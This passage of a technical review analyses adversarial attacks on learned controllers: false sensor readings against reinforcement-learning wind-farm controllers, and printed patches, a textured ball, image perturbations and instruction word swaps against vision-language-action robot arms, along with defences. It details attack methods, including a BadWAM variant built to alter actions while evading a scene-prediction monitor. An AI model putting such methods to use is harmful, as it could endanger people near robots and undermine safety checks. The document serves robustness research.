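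The researchers' defence, time-discounted robust training, multiplies the penalty at step t by γᵗ, so it mostly suppresses reactions early in an episode. They derive this from a bound on the attacker's total gain, in which later steps count for less. Compared with the constant penalty, it raised normal reward by an average of 28%. The largest gain, 97%, came on the drawer-closing task, where the new defence gave no protection. The attacker earned 4,860 on that task, compared with 4,760 against an undefended controller and 4 against one trained with the constant penalty. On the other nine tasks, the two defences were about equally robust.

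Discounting is harder to justify for a safety limit. With γ = 0.99, a penalty at step 300 has only 5% of the weight of one at the start, but speeding is equally dangerous at both times.

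## False sensor readings in a wind farm

A wind turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air, and a turbine standing in that wake produces less power. An operator can reduce the loss by turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind. The turned rotor pushes the air sideways, so the wake partly misses the turbine behind. Engineers call this wake steering, and the angle between the rotor and the wind is the yaw offset.

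Turning costs the front turbine some of its own power. Simley, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *Results from a Wake Steering Experiment at a Commercial Wind Plant*, measured this loss on a turbine in France and fitted it to

power at offset γ = cos(γ)ᵖ × power when facing the wind

with p at about 2.3 for winds of 6 to 8 metres per second. At an offset of 20°, the turbine loses about 13%. Suppose, as an invented example, that the front turbine produces 100 units facing the wind and the rear one produces 50 in its wake. Turning the front turbine by 20° cuts its output to 87. If the wake moves aside and the rear turbine rises to 75, the total goes from 150 to 162, a gain of 8%. If the front turbine turns the other way and pushes the wake more squarely onto the rear one, which falls to 45, the total is 132, a loss of 12%.

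The side to which the front turbine should steer its wake depends on the wind direction. When the wind blows a few degrees off the line between the turbines, the wake already passes to one side, and the front turbine should push it further that way. Hodgson and Andersen (2026), in *Wake steering under inflow wind direction uncertainty*, simulated the airflow through a row of four turbines in detail. Turning the first three by 20° raised total power by up to 23%, but only within an 8.5° range of wind directions. When the wind was 5° off the row on the wrong side, the same offset lowered power by 22%.

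### Two turbines and an adversary

In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) attacked learned controllers for a row of two turbines, seven rotor diameters apart. They used the simulator described in *WindGym* (Nilsen, Quick and colleagues, 2026). The simulated wind blew at 6 to 7 m/s, stayed within 3° of the row's direction and had no turbulence.

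Every ten seconds, the controller reads the yaw offset, wind speed, wind direction and power of each of the two turbines, along with the ten previous values of each, for a total of 88 numbers. It needs the earlier readings because a wake takes about a minute and a half to reach the second turbine, or longer if the air in the wake moves much more slowly than the free wind. The controller outputs a change in yaw offset for each turbine, and the sign of the change determines which way the turbine turns. The reward is the pair's power divided by what it would have produced with both turbines facing the wind, minus 1.

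The adversary is a second network, also trained with PPO. It receives the true readings, chooses an error for each one, and earns the negative of the controller's reward. Shi and colleagues could not make a walking robot fall with such a reward, but here the reward measures exactly the harm that the attacker wants to do. Each error starts at zero and changes by at most a tenth of its limit per step:

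εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + Δₜ, with |Δₜ| ≤ εₘₐₓ/10 and |εₜ₊₁| ≤ εₘₐₓ

An error therefore needs at least 100 seconds to reach its limit and 200 seconds to swing from one extreme to the other.

| Reading | Largest error | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 4 m/s | True wind of 6–7 m/s |
| Wind direction | 10° | True wind within 3° of the row |
| Yaw offset | 20° | Largest offset in the French field test: 20° |
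| Power | 0.5 MW | Full power of one turbine: 2 MW |

Quick and colleagues suggest that limits of this kind can keep an attack physically plausible, but these errors are large for such light winds. A true wind of 6.5 m/s can read as 2.5 or 10.5 m/s. Because wind power grows with the cube of wind speed, the higher reading corresponds to about four times the actual power. The yaw reading depends on the measured wind direction, so the errors in the two can total 30°.

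The direction error of 10° is about five times the 2° bias that Simley and colleagues found in a real wind vane at similar speeds. Hodgson and Andersen found that a bias of 3° to 4° was enough to eliminate the gain from steering. The adversary can also falsify each turbine's readings separately, so two neighbours could report wind directions 20° apart, which a simple comparison would expose. The 10° error looks small only on the network's scale, which maps the full circle to the range from −1 to 1. On that scale, 10° is 0.056, while the power error is 0.5.

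### Three training schedules

The researchers compared three ways of training the controller and adversary together.

In the "Arms Race", each new controller trains only against the latest adversary, and the next adversary trains only against that controller. This is close to the alternating training of the simulated walkers. In "Synthetic Self Play", each new controller trains against a pool containing all the earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise, with one drawn at random for each episode. In "Self-Play", the controller and adversary learn at the same time, so each faces a constantly changing opponent.

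A fourth controller trained on sensor noise alone. In each episode, every reading had a constant bias, drawn at random from within the adversary's limits, and the wind speed and direction also had fresh random errors.

The researchers then picked, from each schedule, the controller that did best on average against that schedule's own adversaries. They tested these three and the noise-trained controller against the strongest adversaries from all the schedules, in five wind conditions. The Arms Race controller always gained at least 7.9% over turbines that simply face the wind. The noise-trained controller lost as much as 39%, and another controller in the comparison lost 32%.

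These losses are much larger than the benefit the controllers are meant to provide. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, Nilsen, Quick and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for four turbines in turbulent wind. The controllers lost about 12% before training and gained about 6% after it. The two wind farms differ, but comparing them suggests that the adversary did more than cancel a trained controller's benefit.

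The noise-trained controller's failure fits the results from walking robots, where training on random disturbances gave little protection against adversarial ones. Some of the difference may come from timing, though, because the bias in the noise stayed fixed during each episode, while the adversary could raise, lower and reverse its errors. Random errors that drift as fast as the adversary's would make a fairer comparison.

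The 7.9% is the worst result against a small set of adversaries, which may not include the most dangerous one. Quick and colleagues report that the Arms Race adversaries consistently beat the controllers they had trained against, so a new adversary trained against the winning controller might well push it below the baseline. Shi and colleagues ran that kind of test on their improved robot. Quick and colleagues also chose the winner using the same five wind conditions in which they later tested it. Each result is an average over the five, so it may hide a loss in one of them.

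The ranking of the schedules is even less certain. The researchers warn that results vary widely between training runs and would almost certainly change with different random starting points. Self-Play also ran in a single copy of the simulation, while the other two schedules used six at once.

### Turning too far

In the attack on the noise-trained controller that Quick and colleagues describe in detail, the adversary made the controller call for offsets so extreme that they would probably break a real turbine. It might instead have done harm by making the front turbine turn the wrong way or too little.

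A rough calculation suggests that the largest losses need such offsets. In the example above, turning 20° the wrong way cost 12%. If both turbines turn by 45°, the cosine formula leaves each with at most 45% of its power in clean wind. Together they produce no more than 90 units instead of 150, a loss of at least 40%. (Simley and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller offsets, so the figure is only approximate.)

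During this attack, the adversary made the rear turbine's power read zero, which was within its 0.5 MW limit because the turbine produces so little in light wind. A turbine that produces nothing looks like one deep in a wake, and the natural response is to turn the front turbine further. If the reading stays at zero, the controller may keep turning it. This is probably part of the explanation, although the adversary also falsified other readings at the same time. The controller's design makes the problem worse because it outputs changes in the offset, so small errors in the same direction add up. A false yaw reading then hides how far the turbine has already turned.

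Against the same adversary, the best Arms Race controller produced 15.8% more power than the baseline. The adversary learned only from the power lost and, unlike the attack on the battery, did not have to aim for a reversed command. Pushing the offset to an extreme lost more power than reversing it would have.

### Forgetting, and training that doesn't settle

A controller that trains against one opponent can lose skills that this opponent doesn't test. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. As the Arms Race went on, its controllers generally did worse without an attack. The controller from the sixth round could no longer cope with ordinary sensor noise, and the one from the ninth could no longer operate properly with true readings. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the lowest performance with true readings in the fourth round and describes a recovery after the sixth, which is hard to square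 with this.)

Training against a pool of opponents is meant to prevent forgetting, and it did for most rounds. The pool-trained controllers were the best in nearly every round, both with true readings and with ordinary noise, but after the eighth round they too got worse with true readings. One possible reason is that every opponent in the pool is equally likely to be drawn, so ordinary noise makes up less of the training as the pool grows. Reserving a fixed share of episodes for normal operation would avoid this. Shi and colleagues did something similar by keeping their adversary's share of training small.

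The adversaries also showed forgetting, since later ones from the Arms Race and the pool did less harm to a controller based on a wake model than the first ones did.

If training converged, each controller's score against its own adversary would level off. Self-Play's did, but with the adversary winning. The other two schedules showed no sign of settling, and Quick and colleagues think none of the three is likely ever to settle. The controller and adversary can cycle, as in alternating training. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* describes forgetting and cycling in drones that train by chasing each other. Its remedy is to train against a more elaborate population of opponents, using the same general method as the GRAD defence for simulated walkers.

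Without convergence, an engineer has no reason to expect the last controller to be the best. They have to save the controllers from every round, test each one against many adversaries and with true readings, and choose among them. The strongest Arms Race controller came from the seventh round, and the controllers from the rounds just before and after it had lost important behavior learned earlier.

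Testing adversaries only against controllers from the same training schedule can give a misleading picture of their strength. Self-Play's adversaries looked by far the strongest against Self-Play's controllers, but the Arms Race produced the strongest adversary when the researchers tested them against controllers from other schedules. The Self-Play controllers may have been easier to beat.

### A controller that can do only limited harm

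Quick and colleagues also tested a controller that doesn't learn. It feeds the measured wind speed and direction into PyWake, a simple wake model, and picks the yaw offsets predicted to produce the most power. It did very well with true readings. Four of the Arms Race adversaries cut its output to about that of turbines facing the wind, so the controller no longer helped but did little harm.

If a false reading put the wind direction 10° off the row, the model would place the centre of the wake about 1.2 rotor diameters from the rear turbine. It would then predict that the wake hardly affected that turbine, so the controller would leave the turbines facing the wind instead of turning them to steer the wake.

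It seems that false readings could push the controller below the baseline, although the researchers claim that this structure makes that impossible. Suppose the true wind is 2° to one side of the row and the attacker makes it read as 2° to the other side. The model's recommended setting then turns the front turbine the wrong way, which moves the wake towards the rear turbine. Hodgson and Andersen simulated this kind of error, in which each turbine has the correct local wind direction but the central controller uses a different one, and found losses as well as gains. A 4° error could therefore do more harm than a 10° error. The adversaries trained mainly against learned controllers, so their training did little to steer them towards this attack.

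The structure still limits the damage, because every offset it recommends would be sensible for some wind. In the invented example, turning the wrong way reduces output by 12%, compared with at least 40% when both turbines turn by 45°. Engineers can reduce the risk further by making the recommended offset change gradually when the wind is nearly in line with the row, so that a small error can't switch it from a large turn one way to a large turn the other. *Robust active wake control in consideration of wind direction variability and uncertainty* proposes a controller that allows for direction errors in this way. Such a controller uses smaller offsets, so it gains less when the readings are correct.

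The claimed protection also depends on the assumption that the turbines have access to the true wind direction. In the simulation, the attacker can falsify the direction fed to the wake model, but the turbine applies the chosen offset relative to the true wind. An offset of zero therefore always means facing the wind, whatever the sensors report. The baseline has the same protection.

In a French field test, Simley and colleagues steered a turbine by adding an offset to the wind vane signal sent to its yaw controller. The turbine then turned until the altered signal showed it to be facing the wind. An attacker with access to that signal could do the same. A 10° error would turn a turbine meant to stand 20° off the wind to 30° off, raising its power loss from about 13% to 28% by the cosine formula. An ordinary turbine without wake steering would also turn away from the wind, so the baseline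 power output would fall too.

Quick and colleagues acknowledge that a false reference could turn the turbines all the way around, but argue that real controllers usually have safety limits to prevent this. A limit on the commanded offset, like the 20° in the field test, doesn't help if the turbine measures the offset from a false wind direction. The wind direction itself needs an independent check. Simley and colleagues used a laser instrument on top of the turbine to measure the oncoming wind, which revealed the vane's 2° bias.

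### From two turbines to a real wind farm

Two turbines are enough to show that coordinated errors can defeat a controller trained on noise, and a small simulation made it practical to compare several schedules over many rounds. The simulated gains are probably larger than a real pair would achieve. Turbulence mixes faster air into a wake and weakens it, which leaves less lost power for steering to recover. In the field test, steering made little difference between 6 and 8 m/s, a range that includes all the wind speeds in this simulation, partly because the wind direction varied too quickly for the turbine to follow.

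Steady wind could make the attack easier or harder. Natural fluctuations would make false readings harder to notice, but would also make it harder for the adversary to predict the effects of its errors 90 seconds later.

The narrow range of winds may have made robustness easier to learn. If the wind always blows within 3° of the row, a controller can do fairly well by turning the front turbine to one side and largely ignoring the wind sensors. The battery controller became robust in a similar way, by relying more on the clock. A wind farm controller that did this would fail on a real site, where the wind comes from every direction and most directions require no steering. Testing the Arms Race controller in a wider range of winds would show whether it had learned to recognise false readings or just to ignore the sensors.

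Larger farms also make the adversary's task harder to learn. It chooses eight errors at each step with two turbines, but would choose 320 with 80 turbines and the same sensors on each, and the controller would read 3,520 numbers. A controller could then look robust because the adversary is weak.

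## Robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models

A robot arm guided by cameras has far more inputs than a large wind farm, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Researchers who attack such arms use gradients or random search instead of a learned adversary, often to design a pattern they can print and place in front of the camera.

The attacks in this section target vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", into movements. Engineers usually start from a network trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

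### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, divide a VLA into three parts. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A language encoder does the same for each word or part of a word in the instruction. A larger network, the backbone f, combines the two sets of embeddings into an action:

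A = f(Eᵥ(image), Eₜ(instruction))

The action for one arm is typically seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for opening or closing the gripper. Reversing the sign of a position number moves the hand the opposite way along that axis.

OpenVLA, a widely studied public model, produces these numbers as action tokens. It divides the range of each number into levels and gives each level its own entry in a language model's vocabulary, so the model picks movements the way a chatbot picks words. Neighbouring tokens stand for nearly the same movement, so an attack that only changes the token may do no harm, as with the battery controller that chose from a list. UADA, an early attack from 2024 by Taowen Wang and colleagues, therefore pushes the tokens as far as possible from the correct ones on the numerical scale. Their UPA attack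 targets only the three position numbers, to push the arm off course.

Other models generate continuous actions. π0 and RDT start with random numbers and refine them over several steps into a short sequence of movements. π0 does this by flow matching, in which the network outputs a velocity v and each step computes

a ← a + Δτ · v(a, τ, image, instruction)

Here τ measures progress through the refinement, not the robot's time. RDT uses diffusion, a related method that removes some of the estimated noise at each step. A gradient-based attacker must compute gradients through all the steps or pick one step to disrupt. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, also produces continuous actions but does not refine them gradually.

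### Disrupting the image encoder

UADA and UPA need the parameters of the whole model. Xu and colleagues designed an attack, EDPA, that needs only the encoders. It computes a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, to maximise

0.8 · (change in the image embeddings) + 0.2 · (change in their match with the instruction)

The first term is large when adding the patch greatly changes a square's embedding. The second is the average change in similarity between each square and each part of the instruction. Neither term contains an action, so the attacker doesn't need to know what kind of arm the model controls or how the model represents movements.

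The researchers tested EDPA on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks. They ran each task 50 times with each of three random seeds. The table gives success rates averaged over the four sets. In the last column, the attacker had access only to the base model that the victim was built from.

| Model | Actions | No patch | Random patch | EDPA | EDPA from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
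| OpenVLA | Tokens | 75% | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Continuous | 97% | 86% | 35% | 70% |
| π0 | Continuous | 85% | 81% | 54% | 76% |

EDPA was less effective against the two continuous models, but this is weak evidence that continuous actions protect a robot. EDPA attacks the encoder, which runs before the model produces any action. The models also differ in their cameras. OpenVLA uses one fixed camera, while the other two also have a camera on the wrist, and π0 was trained on wrist images from the start. EDPA's patches look rather like robot arms, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm because it appears in nearly every training image from a fixed camera. Wrist images would reduce that dependence.

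How well these attacks work depends heavily on access to the exact encoder. Against π0, a patch made from the base model did little more harm than random colours.

### A patch from the start of a run

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run and must use them to design one fixed patch for the rest of the run. They call the attacker's access "gray-box", but the method needs the model's gradients and its attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the instruction draws on each square of the image.

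The attacker places the patch where attention is strongest in the last observed frame. The patch then has two aims. One is to move the attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from its normal position. The other is to bend the hand's path. For this, the attacker samples 100 directions in which the hand might continue, fits a smooth curve through its past positions and each continuation, and selects the direction d that gives the sharpest bend. The patch maximises

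Σ (shift in attention)² + 12 · Σ cos(angle between the predicted movement and d)

over the observed frames.

The simulated tests covered 1,000 runs for each LIBERO set. The new attack, using patches made from 30 frames, caused OpenVLA to fail in 81% of runs on average. UADA, UPA and a third attack from the same 2024 work caused failures in 55% to 59% of runs when limited to the same 30 frames and 50 updates. Hume, a newer model that generates continuous actions, failed in 84% of runs under the new attack.

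These failure rates are hard to compare with EDPA's. Wang and colleagues say they count every failed run, yet they report only 12% failures for UADA with ten frames on the hardest set of tasks. In Xu's tests, OpenVLA failed 48% of the time on that set without any attack. Wang and colleagues may have counted only tasks that the robot completed when it was not under attack.

The physical test gave clearer results. The researchers printed a patch 18 cm square, stood it in the workspace of a real arm controlled by OpenVLA, and ran 50 trials per condition. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls. They report no trials with a blank or random print of the same size. In Xu's simulation, a random patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 21 percentage points, so an unfamiliar object in view may explain some of the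 drop in the physical test, but probably not most of it.

Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre GPU, and a physical attacker must also print it, so the robot may finish its task before the patch is ready. The attacker would probably have to record the start of one run and attack a later run of the same task.

### A textured ball on the table

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, attacked π0 and RDT with a ball of 3 cm radius and a specially designed surface. They treated both models as black boxes. To improve the texture P, they drew a random pattern Δ of +1s and −1s, ran the robot in simulation with two slightly different textures, and compared the resulting losses:

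estimated gradient = Δ · [L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / 2c

Each estimate takes only two evaluations, even though the texture has 49,152 colour values, but it is very rough. The search used 500 rounds for each combination of model and task and took about a week on one GPU.

The loss gives most weight to making the task fail. It also rewards moving the hand away from its normal path, especially late in the task, and changing its direction of movement from one step to the next. A small term keeps the texture smooth. (As printed, the formulas for failure and path deviation lack the minus signs they need, so minimising them would help the robot. This is presumably a misprint.)

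The tests used 13 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for robots with two arms. Each task had ten random seeds, although success rates such as 83% imply more than ten runs. The table gives the average across tasks.

| Model | Clean table, no ball | Clean table, ball | Cluttered scene, no ball | Cluttered scene, ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 76.7% | 36.8% | 35.7% | 1.8% |
| RDT | 59.5% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 2.0% |

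The ball eliminated about half of the successes on a clean table and about 95% in a cluttered scene with changing light. The losses in percentage points were similar in the two kinds of scene, ranging from 31.2 to 39.9.

Yang and colleagues did not compare the textured ball with a plain one, which might also lower success by distracting the model or getting in the way. In another of their tests, balls with textures optimised only for jerky movement lowered success by 8 to 12 points. If a plain ball does no more harm than those, the full texture accounts for at least 23 points of the loss.

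The researchers then printed the ball and tested it on a real two-armed robot performing five tasks. Average success fell from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT. These drops were about four-fifths as large as those in simulation on the same tasks. The paper doesn't give the number of physical trials, so the uncertainty in these figures is unknown.

### Small changes to the whole image

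A world-action model is trained to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. Some of these models predict future images before they choose an action, which might let a separate program check the plan before the robot moves. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attacked three world-action models that generate continuous actions.

The attacker digitally alters the camera image, changing each colour value by at most 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Like several attacks on simulated walkers, BadWAM maximises the change in the controller's output, which here is a whole sequence of actions.

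The attacker does not need access to the model's parameters. Each time the robot plans a new sequence, the attacker queries the model 17 times to estimate the gradient, much as Yang and colleagues did for the ball. The tests covered 40 LIBERO tasks and 50 RoboTwin tasks, with 20 trials of each.

| Use of the scene prediction | LIBERO, no attack | LIBERO, attack | RoboTwin, no attack | RoboTwin, attack |
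|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training only | 96.5% | 43.1% | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Together with the actions | 98.1% | 61.5% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| Before the actions | 98.4% | 66.1% | 92.9% | 75.4% |

The fall from 96.5% to 43.1% is the largest of the six. The same type of model lost only 7.7 points on RoboTwin.

Random noise with the same limit on each colour value lowered LIBERO success to 71.0% for the second model in the table and 75.2% for the third. These drops are nearly three-quarters as large as those BadWAM caused, so the models are fragile even when nobody is choosing the errors. A gradient attack with access to the parameters reduced success to 49.2% and 52.8%, so the query-based search fell well short of the worst case.

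Li and colleagues found that perturbations made for one model worked almost as well on another, but they left success at 64% to 71%, only 4 to 7 points lower than with random noise.

BadWAM is also slow. The search took almost 30 seconds with 32 queries per plan and about half as long with the default of 16. A real arm would have to stand still during the search, although Li and colleagues note that their prototype spent some of this time collecting statistics.

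A second version of the attack is designed to change the actions without changing the predicted scene, so that a program checking the prediction wouldn't detect it. It was nearly as harmful as the first. On LIBERO, the average change in the prediction fell from 14.01 to 13.04. The reduction appeared in 39 of 40 tasks, but a 7% difference may not be enough to evade a real monitor, and the researchers didn't test one.

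In *PASA-KV*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between world-action models. Their attacker has the model's parameters and computes a patch that disrupts how image information reaches the actions. In an attention layer, numbers called keys determine which parts of the image the action draws on, and numbers called values determine what information it takes from them. The attacker briefly tests each layer, selects the few whose disruption most affects what reaches the actions, and optimises a new patch to change the keys and values in those layers.

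Over 500 simulated runs per model, the patch cut FastWAM's success rate from 92.4% to 0%, but LingBot-VA's only from 92.4% to 87.2% and Cosmos Policy's from 96.8% to 89.2%. The other two designs may be more robust, but Wu and colleagues developed the method on FastWAM and tested one trained copy of each model. An attack developed on LingBot-VA might lower its success rate more.

They also trained FastWAM for a real arm and added the patch digitally to the image from its head camera. The arm failed all ten trials on each of three tasks it could otherwise do. With only ten trials per task, its true success rate on each task under attack could be as high as 28%.

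### Changing the instruction

An attacker can also edit the text instead of the image. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie et al., 2025) tested this on OpenVLA in LIBERO. The attacker uses the model's gradients to find the word that most affects the action, then tries replacements and keeps the most harmful one. Unrestricted replacements made the robot fail 79% of the time on average.

The researchers also tried four restricted versions of the attack. The failure rate was 74% when they replaced the names of objects with vague words such as "it", 56% when they changed attributes such as colour, 52% when they added negations or altered comparisons, and 40% when they made words such as "between" less precise. Some of these failures are not faults in the model. If the attacker changes "red bowl" to "blue bowl" and the robot picks up the blue one, it has followed its instruction. Vague wording can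 also make it impossible for a robot, or a person, to identify which object to pick up.

### Which way the arm moves

Most of these studies report whether the task failed, which is a poor guide to how the arm moved, because an arm that stops short of a cup and one that swings into a bystander both count as failures. There is less evidence about the action outputs themselves.

In the most direct measurement, by Wang and colleagues, the patch usually changed the direction of the hand's movement by 30° to 60° in the first frame where it appeared. At 45°, a hand that should have moved 1 cm forward moves 0.7 cm forward and 0.7 cm sideways. A reversal would need a change of more than 90°. The attack was probably meant to come close to reversing the movement, because the sharpest possible bend in a path is a turn straight back, but it usually fell well short, at least in that frame.

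Yang and colleagues measured how far the hand was from its normal position at each moment. On average, it was off by 19% to 27% of the distance between the normal start and end points, or roughly 8 to 11 cm for a 40 cm movement. Their loss rewards reversals between one step and the next, but this measure doesn't show how often reversals happened.

BadWAM mainly changed the position and gripper commands. Li and colleagues describe a run in which the arm first behaved plausibly, then drifted, knocked things over and failed to get a firm grip on the second object. They don't say how large the changes were or how often the attack reversed the gripper command, which would make the gripper drop an object or close too early.

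The battery did harm when it charged at the wrong time, but an arm can fail without moving backwards, because its gripper only has to miss a handle by a few centimetres. This may be why the size of the change in the action predicts failure better for arms than it did for simulated walkers. Wu and colleagues trained 30 patches for FastWAM, one for each layer, and found that larger changes in the action went with lower success (a correlation of −0.91). The link was less reliable across six different attack methods. In three of the 15 pairs, the attack that changed the actions more did less harm.

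Errors also last in a closed loop. When Wu and colleagues showed the patch only while the robot made its first plan, the model's later actions were again almost normal for the arm's position. But the arm was now in a different position and did not return to its original path.

### Defences

Xu and colleagues tried to protect OpenVLA by retraining its visual encoder. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the new one, v an image and v ⊕ δ the same image with a patch, training minimises

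½ · ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ · ‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary images the same. The second makes the embeddings of patched images match those of the same images without the patch, so the rest of the model can stay unchanged. Training used every intermediate patch that EDPA produced as well as the finished ones, and restarted the patch from random colours every 1,000 updates for variety. The table gives average success on LIBERO.

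| Attack | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 73% |
| Random patch | 53% | 73% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34% |
| UPA | 3% | 39% |
| UADA | 3% | 22% |

The new encoder made random patches harmless and reduced performance only slightly in normal use. Against EDPA, it worked best on the tasks that test spatial relations, where the success rate rose from 0% to 61%. On the longest tasks, the success rate reached only 9%, compared with 51% without an attack.

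Xu and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the EDPA patches for the new encoder. If they reused the old ones, an attacker who knew about the defence could probably push the task success rate below 34%. In the table, UADA did the most harm to the retrained version on all four sets of tasks, which suggests it is a better choice for an attacker with access to the whole model.

Wang and colleagues tested two simple filters against their own attack. Without any change to the attack, compressing the image as a JPEG reduced the robot's average failure rate only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring the image reduced it to 80.2%.

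Wu and colleagues' defence, PASA-KV Guard, achieved the best result. It measures how strongly each part of the image normally influences the action, then weakens any part whose influence rises far above that level. Applied to five layers of FastWAM, it raised success under three patches from 1.3% to 87.5% and left success without an attack at 93.5%. Applied to all 30 layers, it lowered success without an attack to 53.0%, apparently because it also suppressed information the robot needed.

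Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker computed all three patches without the defence in place. An attacker who knew about Guard could include it when computing the patch, because its formula is differentiable, or could target a layer that Guard doesn't cover. In an earlier test, a patch aimed only at the keys of layer 20, which is not one of the five protected layers, reduced FastWAM's success to 0%. Guard might still catch such a patch, because a patch aimed at one layer also disturbs others.

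None of these defences limits what the arm can do once an attack gets through. Li and colleagues tested BadWAM only in simulation because they couldn't predict how violently a real arm might move. They say physical tests would need conservative limits on motion and force, along with an independent safety layer. If those limits rely on joint sensors rather than the camera, a patch can't make the arm exceed them, though it can still make the arm miss the cup.
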